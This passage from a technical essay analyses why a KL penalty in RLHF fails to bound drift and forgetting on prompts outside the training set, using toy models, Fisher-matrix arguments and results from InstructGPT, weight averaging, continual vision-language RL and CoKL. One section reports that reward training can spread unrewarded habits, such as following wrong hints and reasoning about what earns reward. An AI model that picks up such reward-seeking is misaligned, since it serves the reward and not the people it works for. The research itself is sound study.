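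Updates do not always spread to every prompt at full strength. The other part of Tomihari's kernel, which depends on how the features themselves change, can offset the first. GRPO also gives below-average responses a negative advantage, so for words that appear equally in good and bad responses, the increases and decreases in probability roughly cancel. The update therefore mostly spreads whatever distinguishes the rewarded responses from the rest.

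*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finds that lowering the probability of the rejected response can also lower that of the preferred one. The effect is worst when the rejected response is already improbable. On-policy training should suffer less from it, because it pushes down responses that the policy was fairly likely to give.

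### Two prompts that share one parameter

A model with a single parameter *w* shows how large the side effects can be. The model answers yes or no, and the logit of "yes" is *w* × φ(*x*), where φ(*x*) is a fixed number for each prompt *x*. φ(*x*) is 1 for the training prompt and 8 for a prompt that never occurs in training. At the start *w* is 0, so the model is equally likely to answer yes or no to either prompt.

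The gradient for the response "yes" is 0.5 at the training prompt and 4 at the other prompt, so K is 2. With an advantage of 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, one step on "yes" at the training prompt raises *w* by 0.2.

| | Training prompt (φ = 1) | Other prompt (φ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" before the step | 50% | 50% |
| Probability of "yes" after the step | 55% | 83% |
| Change in log-probability predicted by the kernel | 0.1 | 0.8 |
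| Actual change in log-probability | 0.095 | 0.51 |
| Reverse KL | 0.005 nats | 0.24 nats |

The KL on the untrained prompt is 48 times the KL on the trained one. If the average KL on the trained prompt were about 0.02 nats, as in the earlier example of an RLHF run, *w* would be 0.4 and the model would answer "yes" to the untrained prompt 96% of the time.

The density ratio here is infinite, so the density-ratio bound does not limit the KL on the other prompt. The shared parameter does limit it. If the KL on the training prompt stays within 0.005 nats, *w* cannot go much beyond 0.2 in either direction, and the KL on the other prompt cannot go much beyond 0.24 nats. But a developer who sees only the KL log for the training prompt cannot calculate that limit, because it depends on the factor of 8.

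If φ were −8 for the other prompt, the step would cut its probability of "yes" to 17%, with the same KL. If "yes" is the right answer to both prompts, +8 gives helpful transfer and −8 gives forgetting. KL measures the size of the drift, but whether the drift helps depends on the sign of the kernel and which answers are correct.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves that the influence of a single step is symmetric, because the inner product of the two gradients does not depend on their order. A step on the other prompt would therefore change the log-probability at the training prompt at the same rate, 2η. It would also change the log-probability at the other prompt itself at a rate of 16η, compared with only 0.25η at the training prompt when the step is on that prompt. Training on the less sensitive prompt thus changes the log-probability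 at the other prompt eight times as much as at the training prompt.

### Comparing the sensitivity of two sets of prompts

The kernel concerns one pair of responses at a time. To compare average KL on D and on T, one has to go to second order, because KL is at its minimum of zero when the policy equals the reference, and near a minimum the first-order change vanishes. Luo and colleagues carry out this expansion for the KL on an earlier task, and the same steps work for any set of prompts. For a small parameter change Δ,

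$$\mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\!\top}F_D\,\Delta,\qquad \mathbb{E}_T[\mathrm{KL}]\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\!\top}F_T\,\Delta$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the model's answers to a set of prompts are to each change in the parameters. ΔᵀFΔ is the average squared first-order change that Δ causes in the log-probability of an answer, taken over the prompts and the reference model's sampled answers. Half of this average approximates the KL to second order in Δ, and reverse and forward KL are the same at that order.

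In the one-parameter model, the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shift by 0.1 in opposite directions at the training prompt, and half of 0.1² is 0.005, which is the KL in the table. At the other prompt they shift by 0.8, and the same formula gives 0.32 nats. The actual KL is 0.24, so even with one parameter the approximation is poor when a probability moves from 50% to 83%.

For small parameter changes, the largest possible ratio of KL on T to KL on D is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the pair F_T and F_D, which is the maximum of ΔᵀF_TΔ divided by ΔᵀF_DΔ over all changes Δ. In the example it is 8², or 64. It is infinite if some parameter change affects answers on T but not on D.

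The Fisher ratio never exceeds the density ratio C. F_D is an average of one Fisher matrix per prompt, and each matrix contributes zero or more to ΔᵀF_DΔ. If a task makes up 4% of D, ΔᵀF_DΔ is therefore at least 4% of ΔᵀF_TΔ, and the ratio is at most 25. It reaches 25 only if some parameter change affects the task and no other prompt in D. For most tasks the ratio should be well below this bound, and it can be finite even when the task's prompts never occur in D.

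Luo and colleagues conclude that KL on the current task can serve as a proxy for forgetting only when the current and earlier tasks have sufficiently similar distributions. The Fisher comparison suggests a weaker condition, that no available parameter change affects the model's answers on T far more than its answers on D. English and Finnish prompts, for example, may share hardly any words and still depend on the same weights to about the same degree. A small KL on one would then imply a small KL on the other, at least for small parameter changes.

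A large language model almost certainly has some weight changes that fail this condition. For instance, the input embedding table has a row of weights for every token. If a Finnish word fragment almost never appears in the training prompts or responses, changing its row has almost no effect on D but may have a large effect on Finnish. (Some models also use these weights to score output tokens, in which case changing the row slightly affects all outputs.) A developer can't simply compute the worst ratio either, because the full matrix for a model with billions of parameters is far too large to store, and estimating F_T requires prompts from T, as does any guarantee about T.

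### Whether the policy can "drift freely"

The objective does not depend on what the policy does outside D, so it allows any amount of drift there. But training has to reach the new policy through a sequence of updates, which makes the policy less free to drift than the objective allows.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and its logit is *w*₁ on the training prompt and 8*w*₂ on the other prompt. The worst Fisher ratio is infinite, because changing *w*₂ changes the policy on the other prompt but not on D. But plain gradient steps never change *w*₂, because its gradient is zero for every response to the training prompt. In general, if moving the parameters in some direction leaves the log-probability of every sampled training response unchanged, no plain gradient step has any component in that direction. Drift on other prompts is then a side effect of parameter changes that alter the policy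 on D, though it can be very large, as with the φ of 8.

For the same reason, the KL penalty cannot undo drift that leaves the policy's outputs on D unchanged. Near the reference, the penalty contributes approximately −βF_DΔ to the gradient. This term is zero at the first step, when Δ is zero, and it stays zero as Δ grows in any direction that does not affect outputs on the training prompts. If something other than the training gradients moves the policy in such a direction, the RLHF objective does not correct it.

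Most language-model training uses Adam, which can move parameters that barely affect the training prompts. It divides each parameter's update by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients, so parameters with tiny gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Suppose the training prompt's logit is *w*₁ + 0.01*w*₂ and the other prompt's is 8*w*₂, with both parameters starting at zero. Plain gradient steps that raise *w*₁ by 0.2 raise *w*₂ by only 0.002, which puts the other prompt at 50.4%. Adam raises both parameters by about 0.2, which puts the other prompt at 83%. In both cases the training prompt ends up at 55%, with a KL of 0.005 nats. Adam still doesn't move a parameter whose gradient has always been exactly zero.

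Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each step, including weights that no training prompt depends on. The effect is small at the learning rates common in reinforcement learning. With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 700 steps shrink an otherwise untouched weight by about 0.02%.

A bigger problem for the argument is that the gradients change over the many steps of training. Suppose the training prompt's logit is *a*(1 + *b*), the other prompt's is 8*b*, and both parameters start at zero. At first the training prompt is insensitive to *b*, so the kernel is zero and an analysis at the reference model would predict no influence on the other prompt. The first step changes only *a*, but once *a* is above zero, *b* affects the training prompt too and begins to rise. With many tiny plain gradient steps, the other prompt's probability reaches 54% by the time the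 training prompt's reaches 55%, and it is at 99% when the training prompt's is at 88%.

*Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* notes that the kernel can change during training, but cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that an example's relative influence on other examples stays roughly stable during LLM fine-tuning. Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning changes a model's weights in an orderly way. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) split each update matrix into directions and find that the strongest one recovers over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance and evolves linearly during training. The project page *the path not taken* reports that RLVR, unlike SFT, barely rotates the main directions of the weight matrices. It attributes this to a combination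 of a KL anchor, the model's geometry and numerical precision, and offers it as a reason why RL forgets less.

Neither result shows that the favoured direction is harmless to other tasks. The 99% refers only to reasoning gains, and a component that adds almost nothing to those could still change the model's Finnish. But if Δ grows without changing direction, the KL on D and the KL on T both grow with the square of its length, so the ratio between them stays constant. The KL on D would then track the drift on T throughout a run, though it would not bound that drift in advance. This may partly explain the finding in "RL's Razor" that KL on the training task often predicts forgetting.

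### Interference between math problems

Training on one prompt at a time makes side effects easy to see. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles text and images, on one math problem (Q1), then a second (Q2), then a third (Q3), and then Q1 again. They used GRPO with 16 responses per step, no KL term, and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Q2 and Q3 are variants of the same base problem, and Q1 comes from a different family.

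| Point in training | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| After 500 steps on Q1 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| After 50 steps on Q2 | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| After 500 steps on Q2 | 8 | 16 | 7 |
| After 650 steps on Q3 | 11 | 16 | 16 |
| After 25 more steps on Q1 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| After 200 more steps on Q1 | 16 | 5 | 9 |

*Correct answers out of 16 attempts. Each row continues from the row above.*

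The first 50 steps on Q2 improved answers to Q3 more than answers to Q2, and they undid much of the earlier progress on Q1. Returning to Q1 also hurt performance on the Q2 and Q3 family. Before the return, the model solved four variants from that family in 64 of 64 attempts. After 25 steps on Q1 it solved them in 22 of 64, and after 200 steps in 23 of 64. This is the pattern to expect from a kernel that is mostly positive within a family and mostly negative between the two, although the symmetry theorem covers one step and these runs took many.

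The collapse came before the model had improved at all on Q1, so it does not seem to have been a necessary tradeoff for solving Q1. Scores on broader tests fell much less, from 86.8 to 84.8 on MATH500 and from 73.5 to 72.1 on We-Math. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the researchers had picked the starting checkpoint for its high score on a sample of those same tests.

In the smaller models, training on one problem sometimes changed success on other problems more than on the trained one. When Cui and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter version on its first problem for 700 steps, its success on a problem it had not yet trained on rose from 1 in 16 to 13 in 16. When they trained the 4-billion-parameter version on its own first problem, also for 700 steps, its success on that problem fell from 5 in 16 to none. Its success on one untrained problem fell from 11 in 16 to none,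 while its success on another rose from 3 in 16 to 16 in 16.

This setting is extreme because every step trained on a single problem. Ordinary training averages each update over many prompts, so influences in opposite directions partly cancel. The experiment is good evidence that a few steps on one prompt can wreck a skill on another, but it did not measure KL, so it doesn't show whether the KL on Q1 was small when that happened.

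Interference also occurs in more conventional training. Nguyen and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama-3.2 model on about 40,000 math problems. Before training, they had the base model write four solutions to each problem, and they then tracked how each update changed the log-probability of the correct ones. On average the updates lowered it, by more as training went on, and the overall size of the changes also grew. Accuracy on four math benchmarks rose when the models had one attempt per problem, but the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell below the base model's after about 300 steps.

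A drop in the log-probability of old solutions is weak evidence of harm on its own, because it also occurs when a model switches to a different correct method. The drop in success rate at 256 attempts is more serious, because it means the policy rarely or never solves some problems that the base model could occasionally solve. To link the two, Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints and found that the success rate at 128 attempts had fallen further where interference on the test problems was stronger. They argue that on-policy training keeps reinforcing solutions to problems the model already solves often, because those problems supply most of the rewarded responses, while the side effects make the model less likely to solve harder ones. These results all come from math problems much like the training data.

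### Traits that spread without being rewarded

A side effect can also be a general habit. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *s* score how strongly a response shows some trait, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If *s* depends only on the text, its average changes by exactly the covariance of ω and *s*. A trait that tends to occur in responses whose probability rises therefore becomes more common, even if the reward ignores it.

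Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B models on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a hint that another person had suggested some option, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After 100 updates on 16 questions each, they gave the models 512 separate questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half of the time followed almost every wrong hint. For a weak model choosing between four options, following a hint that is right half of the time is more accurate than guessing, so rewarding correct answers also rewarded following hints.

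The Price equation tracked the change in this habit closely, but it does not predict drift on T from data on D. Applying it to a set of prompts requires ω on those prompts, which means running both the pre-update and post-update models on them. The kernel connects an update on D to ω elsewhere. The 512 test questions were also of the same kind as the training questions, except that the hints were always wrong, so the result is evidence that the habit carries over to similar prompts, but not that it carries over to, say, code.

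Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the broader question of why some traits become more common during RL. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures behind these changes, and the researchers verified it on several RL pipelines. Variety in the training may be one such pressure. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes a model more likely to learn to reason about what will earn reward. Sufficiently varied training can make this reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

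If training is spread evenly over 100 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced in 1% of the updates, while a strategy that works in all of them can be reinforced in every update. A strategy that general may well appear on prompts outside D too. Adding more kinds of prompts to D would lower the density ratio for many tasks and bring them under the KL penalty, but it could also select for the strategies most likely to carry over to the tasks still left out.

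## What happened when researchers strengthened the KL penalty

Researchers can test premise 4, that nothing else limits the policy outside the training prompts, by training the same model at several values of β and scoring each version on tasks that the training prompts rarely or never cover. If the penalty also limits drift on those tasks through the shared weights, strengthening it should preserve the scores. Otherwise, a stronger penalty should lower the reward without preventing the drops in score. In the few experiments of this kind, a stronger penalty on the training prompts preserved some skills, but the models learned noticeably less. Methods that train on other text or act directly on the weights usually preserved more.

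### InstructGPT's losses on public benchmarks

Ouyang and colleagues ran such a test in 2022 while building InstructGPT. They started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict internet text, and trained versions with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, an algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy, and they set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.02 by default. Training ran for 256,000 episodes on the 31,000 mostly English prompts, so each prompt came up about eight times.

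The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter model. Each test prompt began with a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English translation | 39.93 | 35.07 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| SQuADv2 | 69.75 | 65.90 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP | 35.27 | 35.85 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| QuAC | 45.38 | 48.77 | 36.00 | 46.99 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
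| RTE | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

*Translation scores are BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC test reading comprehension, and their F1 scores measure overlap with the expected answer. HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation of a scene) and RTE (judging whether a passage implies a statement) show percentage accuracy.*

Trained with the default KL penalty, the PPO model scored 13 points below GPT-3 on translation and 18 points below it on SQuADv2, though its accuracy on RTE was 10 points higher. Some of the decline may reflect style. If a model has learned to reply in full sentences, its reply overlaps less with a short expected answer, which lowers its F1 score even when the reply is correct.

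The last column comes from the method that Ouyang and colleagues developed to repair these losses. PPO-ptx adds a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\left[\log\text{policy}(z)\right]$$

Here *z* is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining text, and γ is 27.8. At each step, the program computes the usual PPO gradient and adds γ times a second gradient, which makes a batch of these passages more probable. The run used eight pretraining passages for every episode, or about two million in total. PPO-ptx recovered all of the performance lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of that lost on translation and DROP, and it barely changed how often human raters preferred the model's answers.

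### A hundredfold increase in β

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a stronger KL penalty could repair the losses without pretraining data. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model with γ set to zero and β values up to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and at high β the reward on held-out customer prompts fell substantially. When they varied γ instead, values of 20 or more repaired the losses on both tests. Raising γ also lowered the reward, but only a little at the values needed, and 27.8 worked well at all three model sizes. They concluded that the pretraining data is critical for keeping the original model's abilities.

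Under Korbak and colleagues' formula for the best policy, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds by exp(1/β). This factor is e⁵⁰ at β = 0.02, where the penalty hardly matters, but only 1.65 at the much stricter β = 2.0. A policy near the optimum for β = 2.0 would therefore be close to the reference on customer prompts. If the trained policy came that close to the reference and was still worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, the sweep would be an actual example of little drift on D and harmful drift elsewhere, which the density-ratio argument only shows to be possible.

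However, Ouyang and colleagues did not report the KL on the test tasks. Their scores show that the model forgot, but not how far its response probabilities on SQuADv2 had moved, or whether a higher β reduced that movement, but too little to prevent the forgetting.

### Other explanations for the InstructGPT result

The choice of reference model complicates the comparison. In the β sweep, the reference was the original GPT-3, but training started from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. A strong penalty therefore had to undo the fine-tuning on customer prompts, which helps explain the fall in reward. It would undo the fine-tuning's effects on SQuADv2 only if updates on customer prompts also happened to move the SQuADv2 answers back toward GPT-3's. Ouyang and colleagues report similar results when they used PPO's starting model as the reference.

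A penalty towards the SFT model cannot recover anything lost before PPO began. In the 175-billion-parameter table, the SFT model is already 4.9 points below GPT-3 on translation, over a third of the total drop from GPT-3 to the PPO model, and 3.9 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the one used in the sweep, the SQuADv2 scores are 58.9 for GPT-3, 46.6 for SFT and 48.1 for PPO. These scores suggest that supervised fine-tuning caused the entire drop and that no penalty towards the SFT model could have helped.

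The PPO models started from a different SFT model than the one in the table, though. The table's model had 16 passes over the human-written demonstrations, while the PPO models' starting point had two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. In a separate, longer PPO-ptx run at 1.3 billion parameters, the model's first measured scores on SQuADv2 and DROP were above GPT-3's. If those scores are close to the starting model's, supervised fine-tuning had done little harm on these two tests, and the losses in the β sweep mostly arose during reinforcement learning. The objection is therefore weaker for the sweep than the table suggests.

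A very strong penalty might also cause damage itself. PPO estimates the KL from sampled log-ratios and includes each one, multiplied by β, in the reward. If the log-ratios of different responses to a prompt typically vary by 3 nats, they add about 0.06 points of noise to the reward at β = 0.02 and 6 points at β = 2.0. Noisy updates could change the weights in ways that hurt reading comprehension even while the average KL on customer prompts fell. In that case, the sweep results would reflect a limit of the training method as well as of the prompts.

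PPO-ptx may have succeeded because the pretraining text covers subjects and formats that customer prompts lack, or because it gives the model more examples to learn from. A KL penalty can at best return the policy to the reference, but PPO-ptx scored three points above GPT-3 on HellaSwag. Coverage alone can't easily explain a score above the original model's.

*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) helps separate the two causes, although its experiments concern language modelling, not RLHF. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the model and had it generate examples of earlier tasks. They then trained the model on the new task while applying a strong KL penalty (coefficient 10) on those examples. Of the methods they compared, the KL penalty led to the least forgetting, both with real earlier data and with the model's own samples. Ordinary next-token training on the same data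 was only slightly worse. The frozen copy's samples contain no new human text, so training on examples of the earlier tasks can protect them without a new source of knowledge.

Mixing random pretraining text into RLHF training also doesn't always prevent drift. When Ouyang and colleagues doubled the length of PPO-ptx training to 512,000 episodes, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP fell slightly below GPT-3's. The model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training when they used four pretraining passages per episode instead of eight.

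The sweep is good evidence that increasing β on customer prompts was a poor remedy for InstructGPT's drops in score. It is weaker evidence about what caused them, because nobody measured the KL on the prompts where the scores fell.

### Averaging the weights before and after RLHF

In 2023, Lin and colleagues tested a narrower range of penalties in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, with β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on shared chatbot conversations, then trained it with PPO on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness data. They tested it on common-sense questions, reading comprehension and translation from French. A larger penalty preserved some of the scores on these tasks, but averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF gave a much better balance between the reward and the other scores.

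Lin and colleagues measured losses against the instruction-tuned model, so their figures, unlike those in the InstructGPT table, exclude damage from the earlier fine-tuning. However, their PPO runs began with one pass of fine-tuning on preferred answers, which may have caused some of the change. The experiment also provides little evidence about very weak or very strong penalties. Across more than 20 runs, PPO training consistently collapsed before reaching its best reward when β was below 0.05, and models suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence.

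Weight averaging is a simple operation:

$$\theta_{\text{average}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{before}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{after}}$$

An α of 0 gives the model before RLHF, and an α of 1 gives the trained policy. Values in between keep a fraction α of every change RLHF made to the weights.

The formula for averaging weights doesn't use prompts, so unlike the KL penalty, averaging shrinks all weight changes by the same factor, including those that alter only Finnish answers. Under the Fisher approximation, multiplying a small weight change by α multiplies the KL on any set of prompts by α², so an α of 0.5 cuts the KL to about a quarter on chat, code and Finnish prompts.

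The earlier one-parameter model shows the effect when the changes are not small. After training raised *w* to 0.4, the model answered "yes" 60% of the time on the training prompt and 96% of the time on the untrained one. Averaging with α = 0.2 lowers *w* to 0.08 and the two probabilities to 52% and 65%. The KL on the untrained prompt falls from 0.53 nats to 0.05, without the developer needing any data from that prompt, but the model loses about four fifths of what it learned on the training prompt.

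The α² rule does not explain why averaging did better than the penalty, because to first order, reward and benchmark scores both change in proportion to α, so halving the weight change would halve both the reward gain and the damage. Lin and colleagues' explanation is that the two models rely on partly different internal features, and the averaged model can use both sets. This should help most in layers that serve many tasks. In their experiments, averaging only the lower layers improved both the reward and the other scores. They then developed a version with a separate α for each group of layers, which further improved the trade-off between reward and the other scores and also worked on Mistral-7B, a larger model. They report that at α = 0.2, both forms of averaging reduced the damage to benchmark scores without reducing alignment performance, a much better result than a straight-line trade-off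 would predict.

Averaging also beat nearly all the other methods Lin and colleagues tried, including stopping early, penalising changes in the weights, and LoRA. Replay, which mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common-sense questions and translation. The RLHF data came to 400 million tokens and the pretraining corpus to 1.2 trillion, so even the largest replay set held only about 0.1% of the corpus. The researchers suggest that some abilities were underrepresented in that set. Averaging avoids this problem, but a developer still has to choose α and can only check what it preserves by testing the tasks in question.

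### Five vision-language tasks in sequence

In *RL Forgets!*, published in July 2026, Luo and colleagues tested the penalty in a setting where forgetting is easier to trace. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which handle images and text, on five tasks in sequence: medical images, shortest paths across a grid, mathematics with diagrams, jigsaw puzzles, and financial charts. Older tests can make forgetting look milder than it is, so they chose datasets released in 2025, which the models were less likely to have seen in pretraining.

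The researchers trained the 2-billion and 4-billion-parameter models using GRPO, once with no KL term and once with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.04. Their penalty compares the policy with the previous policy on prompts from the current task. While the model learns about financial charts, for example, the penalty covers only chart questions. Training lasted 300 steps on the medical task and 600 on each later task.

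| Model | β | Accuracy just after learning each task | Accuracy after all five tasks | Average loss on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0 | 55.90% | 44.29% | 14.5 points |
| 2B | 0.04 | 48.82% | 42.32% | 8.1 points |
| 4B | 0 | 59.34% | 48.46% | 13.6 points |
| 4B | 0.04 | 58.67% | 52.15% | 8.2 points |

*The first two accuracy columns are averages over all five tasks. The last column compares each of the first four tasks just after training on it with its score at the end.*

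Luo and colleagues' stage-by-stage scores only partly support their conclusion that the penalty fails to mitigate forgetting and makes the models worse at learning new tasks. In both models, scores on earlier tasks fell about 40% less on average with the penalty. The penalty raised final accuracy by 3.7 points in the 4B model and lowered it by 2 points in the 2B model, where it had reduced new learning by 7 points.

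The path-finding task accounts for much of the difference. Without the penalty, the 2B model reached 54.8% on this task and ended at 17.1%. With the penalty, it reached only 25.9% and ended at 4.4%. It lost fewer points with the penalty because it had reached a lower score, and it kept a smaller share of what it had learned. The penalty did help the 4B model, which reached 53.9% with it and 46.1% without it, and ended at 32.7% instead of 15.3%. The untrained 4B model scored 20.8%, so the run without a penalty ended below its starting point.

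The 2B model probably learned less because its progress was slower, not because the objective capped its accuracy. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the best policy at β = 0.04 could multiply the odds of answering correctly by e²⁵, enough to reach almost perfect accuracy even from a start of 2%. This calculation is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group of responses, but a moderate change in scale would not alter the conclusion. Longer training might have closed some of the gap, though it might also have caused more forgetting.

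This test compared one penalty value with none, in two models and one order of tasks. Variation between training runs could plausibly explain the 2-point difference in the 2B model. A larger β might have preserved more performance on the earlier tasks, or it might have stopped the models from learning. According to Luo and colleagues, *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that the penalty plays only a limited role in retention.

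The runs without a penalty lost general skills as well. Luo and colleagues scored the models on 11 other image-and-text tests after the full sequence. Under plain GRPO, average scores fell from 50.1 to 43.9 in the 2B model, from 59.5 to 53.1 in the 4B model, and from 59.7 to 55.0 in an 8B model. Losses on some tests were much larger. The 8B model fell from 68.2 to 43.3 on questions about scanned documents, for example, while its score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, rose from 50.8 to 66.2. These comparisons included no penalised runs, so they show that GRPO without a KL term can damage other skills, but not whether the penalty would have prevented the damage.

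### Restraining the parameters that moved

Luo and colleagues' alternative, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), replaces the KL penalty with a limit on changes to selected parameters. Ideally the limit would follow the Fisher matrix of each earlier task, but computing that would require stored prompts and extra gradient calculations. CPO instead uses the distance each parameter moved during earlier training:

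1. After each task, the program compares every parameter with its value before the task.
2. Within each weight matrix or other block of parameters, it selects those that moved most and adds them to a protected set. Luo and colleagues selected 10% in the 2B model and 2.5% in the larger ones.
3. During the next task, it adds a penalty proportional to the average absolute change in the protected parameters.
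4. The protected set grows after every task, and the remaining parameters stay free to change.

CPO needs saved weights from earlier stages but no earlier prompts. Luo and colleagues built it on GSPO, a relative of GRPO that compares the probabilities of whole responses. GSPO has no KL term here. In the 4B model, final accuracy was 55.9% with plain GSPO and 67.3% with CPO, although accuracy just after each task was almost the same, at 70.1% with GSPO and 69.7% with CPO. Accuracy on the path-finding task fell from 85.9% to 43.2% with GSPO, and from 83.6% to 73.7% with CPO. CPO also raised final accuracy from 49.9% to 53.8% in the 2B model and from 55.6% to 67.5% in the 8B model.

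The researchers also measured the KL on earlier tasks' prompts, using text generated by the policy saved after each task. It was much lower with CPO than with GSPO, especially in the later stages. The InstructGPT sweep did not include this measurement, which links less forgetting to less drift on the earlier tasks. But the comparison leaves out GRPO with its KL penalty, so it does not show how much that penalty reduced drift on those tasks.

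The theory behind the choice of parameters is less well supported than the results. Luo and colleagues prove that a parameter's expected squared movement is proportional to its Fisher sensitivity, multiplied by a factor that varies between parameters. Their proof assumes plain gradient steps, but they trained with AdamW, which can move parameters with small gradients about as far as those with large ones. How far a parameter moved may therefore depend more on how consistently its gradients pointed in one direction than on how sensitive the answers are to it.

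Their ablations give better support. Protecting an equally large random set of parameters left final accuracy at 56.2%, barely above plain GSPO. Protecting the parameters that moved most with a penalty on the square of each change gave 57.4%. A squared penalty is weak for tiny changes, and in that run many protected parameters each drifted a little. The gain to 67.3% required both protecting the parameters that moved most and penalising the absolute size of each change.

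On the 11 general tests, the 4B model averaged 64.3 after CPO, up from 59.5 originally. Luo and colleagues suggest that skills learned at each stage built up because later stages no longer erased them. But the model's score on RealWorldQA, which asks questions about photographs of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4, lower than the 59.9 it scored after plain GSPO. CPO has no record of which parameters mattered in pretraining, and its protected set is empty during the first task. Training can therefore still weaken a skill that none of the five tasks used.

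### A penalty that preserved mathematics during chat training

In one later study, a stronger KL penalty preserved another skill, but the researchers did not simply apply it to the new task's prompts. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026), researchers at Meituan and Nanyang Technological University trained Qwen3 models on 50,000 maths problems and then on general chat. For the chat stage, they used GRPO with a reward model and compared several KL penalties with no penalty.

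The researchers report scores on a relative scale. For mathematics, 100 is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training without a penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after training without a penalty.

| Penalty | Maths, 0.6B | Maths, 1.7B | Maths, 4B | Chat, 0.6B | Chat, 1.7B | Chat, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
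| Reverse KL | 68 | 26 | −340 | 85 | 102 | 78 |
| Forward KL | 71 | 73 | 45 | 93 | 98 | 102 |
| CoKL | 72 | 75 | 46 | 101 | 101 | 104 |

Forward KL prevented between 45% and 73% of the loss in mathematics, with little or no decline in chat performance. Reverse KL, the direction used in RLHF, worked about as well in the smallest model but much less well in the 1.7B model. In the 4B model, it made the loss several times worse than no penalty did. The relative scale exaggerates that failure. On MATH500, one of the three components, the result was −685, meaning the loss was 7.8 times as large as without a penalty. Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100 points, so the loss without a penalty was at most about 13 points on that test. Even so, a penalty that increases forgetting is a serious counterexample to the idea that more KL regularisation is always safer.

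The researchers drew prompts for CoKL, their own penalty, separately from the chat prompts. Before training, the reference model answered a set of regularisation prompts, a verifier checked the answers, and the program kept only prompts with at least one correct answer. At each training step, the program drew one batch for the chat reward and another from this stored set for the penalty. The results are therefore evidence for a penalty on separately chosen prompts, but they do not show that a higher β on the chat prompts alone would have protected mathematics.

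The researchers tried CoKL coefficients of 0.1, 1 and 10 on the 1.7B model. They chose 1 because 0.1 preserved less mathematical ability and 10 held back chat learning. Raising the number of regularisation prompts per batch from 8 to 16 preserved substantially more mathematical ability and had little effect on chat. Going from 16 to 32 added only a modest gain.

CoKL, short for Correctness-Conditioned KL, is also narrower than an ordinary penalty. If *p* is the reference's probability of a correct answer, the forward KL at a prompt splits into three parts:

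- the KL between the reference's and the policy's overall chances of being right;
- *p* times the KL between their distributions over correct answers;
- (1 − *p*) times the KL between their distributions over wrong answers.

CoKL penalises only the KL over correct answers. Suppose the reference model gives two correct solutions probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.7. Training raises those two probabilities to 0.6 and 0.3 and scales down the probabilities of all the wrong answers in proportion. The full forward KL is 1.03 nats, although the model has only become more accurate. CoKL is zero, because the first solution is still twice as likely as the second.

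An ordinary penalty opposes such improvements, and the cost grows with β. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and the penalty covers the same prompts, the best policy under a full reverse KL penalty answers correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-p}{p}\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

For a reference model that is right half the time, this is above 99.9% at β = 0.1, but only 73% at β = 1 and 52% at β = 10. A developer who uses a very large β to protect other tasks therefore loses most of the improvement on the trained task.

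## Evidence of drift in code, mathematics, other languages and rare prompts

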